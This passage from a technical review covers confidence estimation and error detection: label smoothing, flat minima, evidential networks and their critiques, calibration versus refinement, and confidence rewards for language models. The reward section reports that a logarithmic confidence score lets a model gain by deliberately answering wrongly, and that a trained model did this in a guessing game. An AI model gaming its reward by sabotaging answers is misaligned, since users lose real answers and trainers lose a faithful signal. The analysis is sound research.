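On CIFAR-10, label smoothing hardly changed accuracy but lowered this network's AUROC by almost nine points, and it lowered AUROC by a similar amount in the two other network designs. Focal loss did less damage. On CIFAR-100, it cut this network's ECE from 14.98% to 5.66% and hardly changed its AUROC. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was half a point higher than cross-entropy's in this network and about half a point to a point lower in the other two. The evidence against focal loss is therefore mainly that it doesn't consistently improve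 AUROC.

The later paper overstates how much mixup and label smoothing increase AURC. Its text gives increases of 6.75 and 16.37 percentage points, but its table lists AURC multiplied by 1,000, so the increases are about 0.7 and 1.6 points.

Zhu and colleagues explain the results by splitting a classifier's avoidable loss into two parts. The calibration loss measures how far a stated confidence is from the average accuracy at that confidence. The grouping loss measures how much the true chance of being right varies among inputs with the same confidence. In the earlier example of two groups that both get 0.7 but have true rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the squared calibration loss is 0 and the grouping loss is 0.04. Lowering every confidence can reduce the calibration loss and increase the grouping loss. Their plots show this for label smoothing, where the average confidence of right answers fell during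 training and the confidences of right and wrong answers overlapped more.

Temperature scaling did not help either. With the temperature fitted on validation images, AUROC fell by 0.2 to 1.8 points in all six combinations of network and dataset. Even a temperature chosen on the test set raised AUROC by less than 0.3 points.

### Why label smoothing damages the order

The result is puzzling at first because the smoothed targets keep the right order. If an answer has probability q of being correct, its target is (1 − α)q + α/K, which rises with q. A network that learned these targets exactly would rank its answers perfectly by their chance of being correct.

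Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, therefore look at inputs that the network has not learned well. They subtract the training signal of cross-entropy from that of label smoothing, which leaves the extra downward push that smoothing puts on each logit. For the largest logit it is

α · (1 − P_error − 1/K)

where P_error is the chance that the answer is wrong. The more likely the answer is to be right, the harder the push.

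Take two images, each with a confidence of 0.9 in a ten-class problem with α = 0.1. The answer has a 95% chance of being right for the first image and 40% for the second:

| Push on the largest logit | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.050 | −0.50 |
| Label smoothing | −0.035 | −0.53 |
| Extra push from smoothing | −0.085 | −0.03 |

The extra push toward lower confidence falls mainly on the image whose confidence was justified. But the full loss still pushes confidence down much harder on the second image than on the first. The difference between the two pushes is only a tenth smaller than under cross-entropy, so the formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

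Measurements on trained networks support the explanation. Xia and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with the same softmax score. The wrong answers had larger top logits than the right ones in the networks trained with label smoothing, but similar top logits in the network trained with cross-entropy.

### Tests on ImageNet and street scenes

Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to classify every pixel in photographs of city streets. They varied only α within each comparison and left out mixup and similar techniques because these also change the labels.

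Label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate at high coverage but raised it at low coverage. When errors on ImageNet were limited to 1%, the label-smoothed networks could classify almost none of the images. In one street scene, the smoothed network classified part of a pavement as road with very high confidence. The cross-entropy network made the same mistake with much lower confidence.

They then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not trained on. These are the numbers of errors among the 9,088 most confident answers, a coverage of 10%:

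| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | Transformer, photographs | Transformer, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94 | 74 | 90 | 35 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 158 | 102 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 196 | 161 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 254 | 294 |

Label smoothing at the common setting of α = 0.1 raised the total number of errors from 168 to 470 for the ResNet and from 125 to 260 for the Transformer. Most of the ResNet's additional errors were on sketches, which fits the idea that smoothing does the most harm where the network has learned least. The effect was weaker on two small tabular datasets.

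Xia and colleagues note that label smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that papers sometimes don't mention it. They suggest that label smoothing is one reason why, for some very accurate models available for download, confidence scores are poor at ranking wrong predictions below correct ones.

### Repairing the order with logit normalisation

The larger top logits of wrong answers offer a way to undo the damage without retraining. Xia and colleagues use a post-hoc method from Cattelan and Silva. It subtracts the average logit, divides the logits by their p-norm, (Σ |z_k|^p)^(1/p), and uses the largest result as the confidence. The user chooses p on validation data. With p = 2, two ten-class predictions can change places:

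| Logits | Softmax score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 and eight of −1.125 | 0.947 | 0.808 |
| 10, 7 and eight of −2.125 | 0.953 | 0.735 |

The softmax score depends mainly on the gap between the top two logits, which is 3 in both rows. The normalised score depends on their ratio, so it is lower in the bottom row, where both logits are large. A label-smoothed network is more likely to be wrong in the bottom row.

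Xia and colleagues prove that adding the same positive amount to every logit lowers the normalised score when all the logits are positive. Their method subtracts the average logit, which cancels any such shift, so the proof doesn't directly cover it. They argue that the method still works in practice because the few large logits dominate the score, as in the example.

In experiments, normalisation brought the label-smoothed networks close to the cross-entropy networks in selective classification, while keeping their higher accuracy at full coverage. It made little difference to the networks trained with cross-entropy, as expected if their top logits carry no extra information about errors.

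*MaxSup* (2025) changes the training instead. Label smoothing is equivalent to adding a penalty to the cross-entropy, equal to α times the difference between the labelled class's logit and the average logit. When the network is wrong, this penalty lowers the correct class's logit rather than that of the overconfident wrong class. MaxSup penalises the largest logit, whichever class it belongs to. If Xia and colleagues' explanation is right, this should also do less harm to the ranking of examples by confidence.

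### Flat minima

Zhu and colleagues found more promise in methods that search for flat minima, where small changes to the network's weights barely raise the loss. For a prediction to stay correct under such changes, the correct class must score well above the others, so they expected flatter minima to widen the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

They tested two existing techniques. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from several points in training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains on the worst loss within a small neighbourhood of the current weights. Their own method, FMFP, combines the two. The table compares them with Moon and colleagues' correctness ranking loss, with all figures in percent:

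| Network, dataset and measure | Cross-entropy | Ranking loss | SAM | SWA | FMFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10, AUROC | 90.8 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10, ECE | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100, AUROC | 85.0 | 86.3 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 87.2 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100, ECE | 15.7 | 11.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100, AUROC | 87.8 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
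| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100, ECE | 7.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 6.1 |

FMFP had a higher AUROC than the ranking loss in all eight combinations of network and dataset. SAM alone had a lower AUROC than the ranking loss with two networks on CIFAR-100, and SWA alone with one of those two, although the paper claims that each method beat it in every combination. FMFP also made the classifiers more accurate. Judging from the AURC figures, the ResNet's error rate on CIFAR-100 fell from about 28% to 25%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet of the same design had an AUROC of 84.7% with FMFP, compared with 79.5% with cross-entropy and 82.5% with the ranking loss.

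However, flatter minima don't cancel the harm from label smoothing. Xia and colleagues trained their Vision Transformer with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which seeks flatter minima, throughout, and label smoothing still doubled its confident errors.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not overturned these findings, but has done little to retest them directly. *h-calibration* (2025) cites a dozen papers that report negative results for training-time calibration, and adds that such training tends to lower accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot left focal loss and mixup out of their main comparison.

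Gillis and Trappenberg still list focal loss and label smoothing as methods that target calibration directly. CALS may be an exception to the pattern. In experiments by Mendes and colleagues, it improved both calibration and error detection on CIFAR-100, though against a weak baseline.

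## Outputs that count evidence

Softmax probabilities don't separately indicate whether an input is unfamiliar or ambiguous. Evidential networks are meant to distinguish these cases by outputting an amount of evidence for each class.

### From evidence to probabilities

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the softmax with a function that sets negative outputs to zero. The result for class k is its evidence, e_k. With K classes, the network's probabilities are

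p_k = (e_k + 1) / S, where S = Σ e_k + K

The numbers α_k = e_k + 1 also define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities. Its average is p, and it becomes narrower as S grows. With no evidence, every set of class probabilities is equally likely.

Vacuity measures the lack of evidence:

vacuity = K / S = K / (total evidence + K)

It is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. Here are three cases with three classes. The spread is the standard deviation of the first class's probability under the Dirichlet distribution, and the chance of error assumes that the network's probabilities are right:

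| Evidence | Probabilities | Spread | Vacuity | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 9, 0, 0 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

An input can have low vacuity and still a high chance of error. In the bottom row, the network has plenty of evidence that the input is ambiguous, so vacuity is lowest there, but its answer will be wrong two times in three. A system that answered only when vacuity was below 0.1 would accept this input and decline the one in the middle row, which it would probably get right. Ranking inputs by their largest probability puts the middle row first, as error detection requires, but gives the other two rows the same score.

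### Training the evidence

Sensoy and colleagues average the squared error over the Dirichlet distribution and add a regulariser. The loss on one example is

Σ (y_k − p_k)² + Σ p_k (1 − p_k) / (S + 1) + λ · KL

The first term is the Brier loss, and the second shrinks as the Dirichlet distribution narrows. The third sets the network's evidence for the labelled class to zero and takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting Dirichlet distribution and the one with no evidence, so it penalises only evidence for the wrong classes.

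With evidence of 9, 0 and 0 and λ = 1, the loss is 0.06 if the label is the first class, and the regulariser adds nothing. If the label is the second class, the loss is 3.85, including 2.29 from the regulariser. The weight λ rises to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, because a strong penalty at the start could leave the network with no evidence for examples it would otherwise have learned later.

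Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on cross-entropy, but these produced excessive evidence and less stable results. With the squared loss, a small network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes reached 83% accuracy, compared with 76% for an ordinary network and 84% for Monte Carlo dropout. On images from the other five classes, its predictive entropy was higher than any alternative's. Every answer on those images is wrong, so this test alone can't show whether a network is less certain when it is wrong than when it is right. Accuracy on familiar images rose as Sensoy and colleagues lowered the vacuity threshold for answering, but they didn't show how accuracy changed with a threshold on the softmax score.

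### Prior networks

*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) also trains a network to output a Dirichlet distribution, but gives it explicit targets for that distribution. The target is a narrow distribution centred close to the correct class for training images, and the flat distribution for images from outside the training distribution. The method therefore needs outside images, real or synthetic.

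Malinin and Gales set each Dirichlet parameter α_k to exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit for class k. The mean of the Dirichlet distribution is then the softmax of the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same class probabilities as logits of 4, 3 and 2, but the α_k sum to 11.1 in the first case and 82.1 in the second. Cross-entropy depends only on the class probabilities, so it leaves this sum undetermined. They concluded that a network needs a different loss to learn it.

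The following results, all AUROCs in percent, are for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Differential entropy measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is:

| Task | Ordinary network, softmax score | Prior network, largest probability | Prior network, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors on CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 90.9 |
| Detecting house numbers (SVHN) | 90.1 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
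| Detecting TinyImageNet photographs | 87.5 | 94.3 | 94.6 |

The prior network was much better at recognising outside images but no better at finding errors, as measured by AUROC. Its AUPR-Error was higher (52.7 against 48.7), although its error rate was also slightly higher (8.5% against 8.0%). The largest probability worked better than differential entropy for finding errors.

Differential entropy was most useful when familiar inputs were ambiguous. Malinin and Gales added strong noise to handwritten digits and tried to separate them from characters of other alphabets. The ordinary network's predictive entropy had an AUROC of 58.4%, because noisy digits also gave uncertain predictions. The prior network's differential entropy reached 99.8%.

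### Does the evidence grow with the data?

If vacuity measures a lack of knowledge, it should fall as the training set grows. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that evidential losses do not produce this behaviour. Their simplest example is a coin with an unknown chance of heads, which here lands heads in six of ten tosses. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex, so averaging either loss over a range of probabilities gives a value at least as high as the loss at the average probability. Without a regulariser, the loss is therefore lowest when the predicted distribution puts all its weight on 0.6, which means infinite evidence after ten tosses.

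It is hard to train a network to estimate how certain it should be about a probability, because the data contain outcomes but not probabilities. The network can learn the probability from many outcomes, but no label shows the right degree of certainty.

A regulariser stops the evidence from growing to infinity, but its weight, λ, determines how much uncertainty the network outputs. In a simulation with ten tosses of a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues found complete certainty at λ = 0.00001 and almost complete ignorance at λ = 10.

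In the simulation at λ = 0.1, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 6.5 bits after 100 tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000, so the simulation does not show that more data fails to reduce uncertainty. These values match a calculation that applies the penalty once to the whole data set. Evidential training applies the penalty to every example, so the penalty grows as fast as the data and the best distribution stays equally wide.

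Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derive the exact solution for a family of losses based on cross-entropy, with a penalty on all evidence. If η_k is the true chance of class k, the loss is lowest at

α_k = 1 + η_k / λ

The size of the training set does not appear in the formula. For true chances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it gives:

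| λ | α | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8, 3, 2 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 71, 21, 11 | 0.03 |

The total is K + 1/λ whatever the true chances are. A network that reached this solution would have the same vacuity on every familiar input, so vacuity could not rank them. Any ranking by vacuity would come from real training falling short of this solution.

Shen and colleagues also correct an error in two of the earlier paper's proofs, which give the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as zero instead of minus infinity. As a result, the theorem about very small values of λ fails. The other theorem says that uncertainty does not vanish when λ is too large, and this in fact holds for every λ above zero.

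The formula does not cover the original regulariser of Sensoy and colleagues, which exempts the labelled class. With that regulariser, the vacuity that minimises the loss depends on how ambiguous the input is. In a two-class problem with evenly split labels, the loss at λ = 1 is lowest when each class has evidence of about 0.12, which gives a vacuity of 0.89. If the label is always the same, the loss keeps falling as evidence for that class grows, so the vacuity approaches zero. More data changes neither result. This regulariser therefore discourages evidence of 30, 30 and 30, but it does so by making vacuity measure ambiguity as well as ignorance.

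Shen and colleagues then trained several evidential methods on increasing amounts of data. Test accuracy rose, but the mutual information used as the measure of epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. Smaller values of λ always improved the detection of unfamiliar images. The researchers conclude that these methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which learn to output a large evidence total on training data and may output a smaller one on other inputs.

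Their remedy is to train several networks, each on a different random subset of the data, and then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This spread should shrink as data accumulate, because the networks' predictions will differ less. The resulting network was among the best at both detecting unfamiliar images and selective classification, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-100. It needs only one pass per prediction, but training takes much more computation.

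In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose judging the reported uncertainty by how much predictions for one input would vary across networks trained on many new training sets of the same size. This variation is the uncertainty due to limited data. They find that evidential methods do not reproduce it.

### What the defenders answer

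One reply is that many uses only require ranking inputs by uncertainty. An evidential network can detect unfamiliar inputs if it gives them higher vacuity than familiar ones, even if the values have no meaning of their own. Jürgens and colleagues concede this point. But the theory doesn't guarantee the ranking, so users have to test it on their own task.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) defends high uncertainty away from the training data as an intentional design choice, which follows from the flat starting distribution and the regulariser. That is reasonable for unfamiliar inputs, but the criticism mainly concerns familiar ones, where uncertainty should fall as data accumulate.

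Other researchers accept that the regulariser is a weak point. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) calls the usual regularisers heuristic. *Bi-level Meta-Policy Control for Dynamic Uncertainty Calibration in Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) warns that a poor choice of λ or of the starting distribution can harm both accuracy and calibration. It trains a second network to adjust both while the classifier trains. This may give better settings, but the amount of uncertainty still depends on a choice made outside the data, which the second network now makes.

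### Plug-in losses and the softmax classifier

In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) use a plug-in loss, which applies an ordinary loss directly to the average probabilities p instead of averaging the loss over the Dirichlet distribution. For the squared loss, this removes the term Σ p_k (1 − p_k) / (S + 1). They prove that, for smooth losses, the difference between the two versions shrinks in proportion to 1 / (S + 1). For cross-entropy, a similar result holds as long as the labelled class's probability stays above a fixed minimum.

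The ordinary softmax classifier is a special case of this framework. If the evidence for class k is exp(z_k) and the network does not add 1 to it, the average probabilities are the softmax, as Malinin and Gales had noted. This match in form does not make the sum of exp(z_k) in an ordinary network a measure of how well supported its predictions are.

Hayta and colleagues compared the versions on recordings of 30 spoken words, using the same network design throughout. For each version, they chose a threshold at which 99.9% of the accepted answers were right. The last two columns show the share of all recordings that the system then answered correctly, ranking by predictive entropy or by vacuity. All figures are percentages, averaged over five runs:

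| Training | Accuracy without abstaining | Ranked by entropy | Ranked by vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, cross-entropy | 97.2 | 88.4 | 62.0 |
| Softmax, cross-entropy with regulariser | 96.8 | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Evidential cross-entropy, no regulariser | 96.7 | 75.6 | 47.1 |
| Evidential cross-entropy with regulariser | 96.9 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Plug-in cross-entropy | 96.8 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Evidential squared loss with regulariser | 96.6 | 80.9 | 80.9 |

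The ordinary softmax classifier, with entropy as the ranking score, answered the most recordings correctly. Averaging the loss over a Dirichlet distribution did not by itself make vacuity useful, but adding the regulariser did. In the regularised evidential networks, vacuity and entropy gave almost identical results. This fits the calculation above, in which the regulariser removes evidence from ambiguous inputs. With the regulariser, vacuity helps find errors largely because it duplicates the information in entropy.

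The plug-in result is harder to interpret because Hayta and colleagues list this version as having no regulariser, yet its results resemble those of the regularised evidential network. Under vacuity, its result is 83.6%, against 47.1% for the unregularised network, and the approximation does not explain this difference.

The experiment covers one data set and only familiar words, so it does not test vacuity on unfamiliar inputs, its main intended use. Detecting unfamiliar inputs may also require different settings from finding errors. The regulariser made vacuity better at finding errors here, whereas Shen and colleagues, who used a different form of penalty, detected unfamiliar images best with a very small λ.

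### GUIDE: teaching a frozen network's monitor when to be uncertain

An evidential output can also be added to a trained classifier, as a confidence head can. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (2022) trains a small network on a classifier's internal features to output a Dirichlet distribution. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) also converts pretrained models into evidential ones.

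Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, argue that evidential models added to a trained classifier often inherit its misplaced confidence. Their method, GUIDE, leaves the classifier frozen. A calibration stage first identifies the most informative internal features, so the user does not have to choose layers by hand. GUIDE then uses these features to build a noise-based curriculum that teaches the evidential model when to be uncertain and by how much.

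This addresses a gap in the original evidential loss, which includes no examples of unfamiliar inputs. Prior networks do this with outside images. An earlier version of the GUIDE paper, *Guided Uncertainty Learning Using a Post-Hoc Evidential Meta-Model* (2025), notes that previous methods for frozen networks often do worse on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.

Barker and colleagues report that GUIDE detects unfamiliar inputs and adversarial attacks better than existing methods, with headline figures of about 77% and 80% respectively, and that it preserves performance on familiar data. These figures do not measure how well GUIDE detects the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Because its curriculum is based on noise, GUIDE may also be less prepared for clean images of unknown objects than for degraded images.

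## Does better uncertainty cost accuracy?

Freezing the classifier, as GUIDE does, rules out any loss of accuracy. Methods that retrain the network don't guarantee this, and many researchers describe accuracy and good confidence estimates as competing aims. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) found that networks trained with regularisers that improved calibration were worse at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones than a badly calibrated baseline. *COM-BOM* (2025), which presents a method for choosing the worked examples in a language model's prompt, found that choosing them for accuracy alone harmed calibration and choosing them for low ECE alone harmed accuracy.

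These results show that improving uncertainty estimates can reduce accuracy, but not that it must. Temperature scaling improves calibration without changing any of the classifier's answers, and the abstention methods that Feng and colleagues tested made their networks more accurate.

### Calibration error and refinement error

A proper loss responds to both properties, and Berta and colleagues separate them. Let C be the true class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same output f(X). The expected loss is then

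E[d(f(X), C)] + E[e(C)]

where d is the extra loss from predicting f(X) instead of C, and e is the loss that remains when the prediction is C itself. The first term is the calibration error and the second is the refinement error. For the squared loss with two classes, d is (p − C)² and e is C(1 − C).

Suppose the two classes are equally common and a network has only two outputs, each of which it gives to half the inputs:

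| Network | Probability of class 1 | True share of class 1 | Accuracy | Calibration error | Refinement error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.85 or 0.15 | 0.80 or 0.20 | 80% | 0.0025 | 0.1600 | 0.1625 |
| Late in training | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.82 or 0.18 | 82% | 0.0289 | 0.1476 | 0.1765 |
| Late, recalibrated | 0.82 or 0.18 | 0.82 or 0.18 | 82% | 0 | 0.1476 | 0.1476 |
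| Same output for all inputs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The late network is more accurate than the early one but has a higher loss, entirely because of its calibration error. Replacing its two outputs removes that error. Berta and colleagues prove that, in general, the refinement error is the lowest expected loss that any function of the outputs can reach, so the calibration error is exactly the part of the loss that post-processing could remove.

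Refinement error can fall because a network's answers become more accurate or because its confidence scores better rank the same answers by how likely they are to be right. For example, if the late network's confidence scores separated its answers into a half that is right 96% of the time and a half that is right 68% of the time, its accuracy would still be 82%, but its refinement error would fall to 0.128.

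### A shared optimum

A classifier that outputs the true class probabilities has no calibration error and the lowest possible refinement error. It always picks the most likely class, so no classifier using the same inputs is more accurate. Heng and Soh showed that its softmax score is also the best possible score for choosing which predictions to accept. With enough data and capacity, the same classifier is therefore best for both accuracy and uncertainty. AUROC for detecting errors is an exception, because a less accurate classifier can score higher if its mistakes are easier to detect.

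Real networks don't reach the true probabilities, but they can still be calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove that a predictor is close to calibrated if no smooth adjustment of its outputs can lower its proper loss by much. A classifier with mediocre accuracy can meet that condition.

Berta and colleagues also analyse a simple model with two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier. The direction of the weight vector determines the error rate and the refinement error, while its length determines the confidence. Rescaling the vector to the right length removes all the calibration error and leaves every answer unchanged. But when they train the classifier with a penalty on large weights, the penalty strength that minimises the calibration error differs from the one that minimises the refinement error. A single training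 run therefore can't minimise both, although rescaling the vector afterwards could fix the calibration without increasing the refinement error.

### Added terms that are not proper

Focal loss and CLUE are not minimized at the true probabilities, which are optimal for both accuracy and calibration, so a network trained with them would not reach that optimum even with unlimited data. Its confidence is distorted first. Accuracy also falls if the added term changes which class gets the highest probability or weakens the signal from which the network learns its features. A penalty on calibration error is safer in principle because it is zero at the true probabilities, so adding it to cross-entropy does not move the optimum, though estimates of the penalty from small batches are noisy.

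To detect an improper term, one can choose some class probabilities and check whether outputting them minimises the expected loss. One can also recalibrate a trained network on held-out data and recompute the full training loss. Under a proper loss, moving the outputs to the true frequencies cannot raise the expected loss, so a clear rise suggests an improper term. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) similarly reports that recalibrating a diagnostic model improved all the strictly proper performance measures and worsened most of the improper ones.

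### Competing gradients

Two objectives can have the same optimum and still have conflicting gradients during training. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this conflict is fundamental for language models trained with rewards for right answers. If a model tends to be more confident in its right answers, making those answers more likely raises its average confidence. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering its average confidence, so the gradients for accuracy and calibration oppose each other.

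The proof counts the change in average confidence but treats accuracy as fixed. Suppose a model is right half the time, with a confidence of 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.90, which is 40 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 51% and those two confidence levels stay the same, average confidence rises to 0.901 and the gap shrinks to 39.1 points. When calibration error is the squared gap, raising accuracy this way never increases an overconfident model's error, because average confidence cannot rise faster than accuracy.

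Interference can still occur in practice, and Ma and colleagues measured it. Their method rewards the reasoning and the answer only for correctness, and the stated confidence only for matching the model's accuracy. Without this separation, accuracy and calibration both got worse, so there was no trade-off between them. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

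The same comparison can be made for any classifier by training it once with the uncertainty term's gradient reaching the shared layers and once with that gradient blocked. If accuracy recovers in the second run, the gradients were competing. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) avoids the problem by training the feature layers first, freezing them, and then using calibration losses only to train a linear classifier on top.

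### Labels set aside

Labelled examples held back to fit a confidence head, a temperature or an abstention threshold cannot be used to train the classifier. In *LiST* (2026), returning the calibration images to the training set raised accuracy on every dataset, by up to 0.52%. Training an ordinary network with and without the held-back examples measures their effect on accuracy directly.

The amount of labelled data a method needs depends on how much it has to learn. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to fix a broken confidence estimator*, tuned their logit normalisation with no more than one labelled image per class, whereas a confidence head may need thousands of the classifier's mistakes to learn from. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, avoid a separate calibration set by training the calibrator alongside the network, using cross-entropy for both. They report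 better results than leading calibration methods.

### The choice of checkpoint

In the table above, someone choosing by validation loss would keep the early network and lose two points of accuracy. Berta and colleagues saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the loss was lowest at a point that minimised neither calibration error nor refinement error. They recommend fitting a temperature after every training pass and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after scaling. On three image datasets, this gave a lower test loss than choosing by ordinary validation loss and scaling afterwards. It also helped on most of the larger tabular datasets, but results on small ones were noisier.

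Choosing a network by ECE alone is riskier. In a comparison of seven training methods on SVHN by Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues, the network with the lowest ECE, 0.57%, was 19.6% accurate. That is the share of the most common digit in the test set, so the network had probably learned to give the same answer every time. Reporting the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy next to the one with the best uncertainty score can reveal this kind of loss of accuracy.

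### A reward that keeps both aims

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give a combined objective that provably keeps both aims. They train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes an answer, receives a reward and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earned high rewards. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q as well, and use the reward

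c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier score of the stated confidence.

Under this reward, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right. For an answer with chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, because the Brier score is proper. The expected Brier penalty is then p(1 − p), so the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. A model that gives an answer certain to be wrong and states zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score but a reward of zero.

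A logarithmic score is also proper, but it breaks the second step:

| Chance of being right | Right/wrong reward only | With Brier score | With logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores better than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. To rule this out in general, the penalty after a right answer must exceed the penalty after a wrong one by no more than the reward for being right, at any stated confidence q. The difference between the penalties is 1 − 2q for the Brier score, which is at most 1, and log((1 − q)/q) for the logarithmic score, which grows without limit as q approaches zero. With the logarithmic score, a larger reward for correctness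 therefore narrows the range in which deliberately wrong answers score better but cannot eliminate it.

The Brier score also preserves the guarantee only up to a certain weight. Damani and colleagues' equal weighting is the largest that does. If the weight were 2 instead of 1, the expected reward would be 2p² − p, where p is the chance of success, and a model with less than a 50% chance would earn more reward by deliberately answering wrongly.

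*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) offers another explanation of why the combination works. Suppose a system answers only if its stated confidence reaches a threshold t, and earns 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and nothing for abstaining. Adding up these scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the total gives exactly Damani and colleagues' reward, so a model trained on that reward is in effect trained for all these penalties at once.

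### Measured accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs to make many questions uncertain. These are the results on HotpotQA and the averages on six other datasets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
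|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right/wrong reward, separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Right/wrong reward plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Right/wrong reward plus logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.68 | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

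Accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.9 points lower with the Brier term, a difference of nine of the 1,000 test questions, which is within sampling error. On mathematics, accuracy was 72.7% with the term and 72.9% without it, and ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with the term. The separate classifier had the same ECE on mathematics and ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, but it requires a second large model.

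The logarithmic term led to sabotage not on HotpotQA but in a guessing game that Damani and colleagues designed to be highly uncertain, with an explicit option to give an invalid answer. In that game, the model trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer almost every time and had an accuracy of zero, while the one trained with the Brier score reached 34.4%. On HotpotQA, accuracy also fell to zero when training rewarded only the Brier score and not correctness.

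Later tests were less favourable. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and asked it to state its confidence. Accuracy averaged 56.5% with the combined reward and 57.4% with the right/wrong reward. The combined reward did better on the three easier tests and worse on two sets of problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. On the 2024 set, accuracy was 32.8% with the combined reward and 40.0% with the right/wrong reward. Each set has only 30 problems, but the gap may arise because the combined reward gives less for improving on hard problems. Raising the chance of success, p, from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to an expected reward of p², compared with 0.10 under the right/wrong reward.

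The guarantee also applies to the optimum, which training may not reach. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a similar reward left average stated confidence between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. Those runs were only lightly tuned.

### 523 finished classifiers

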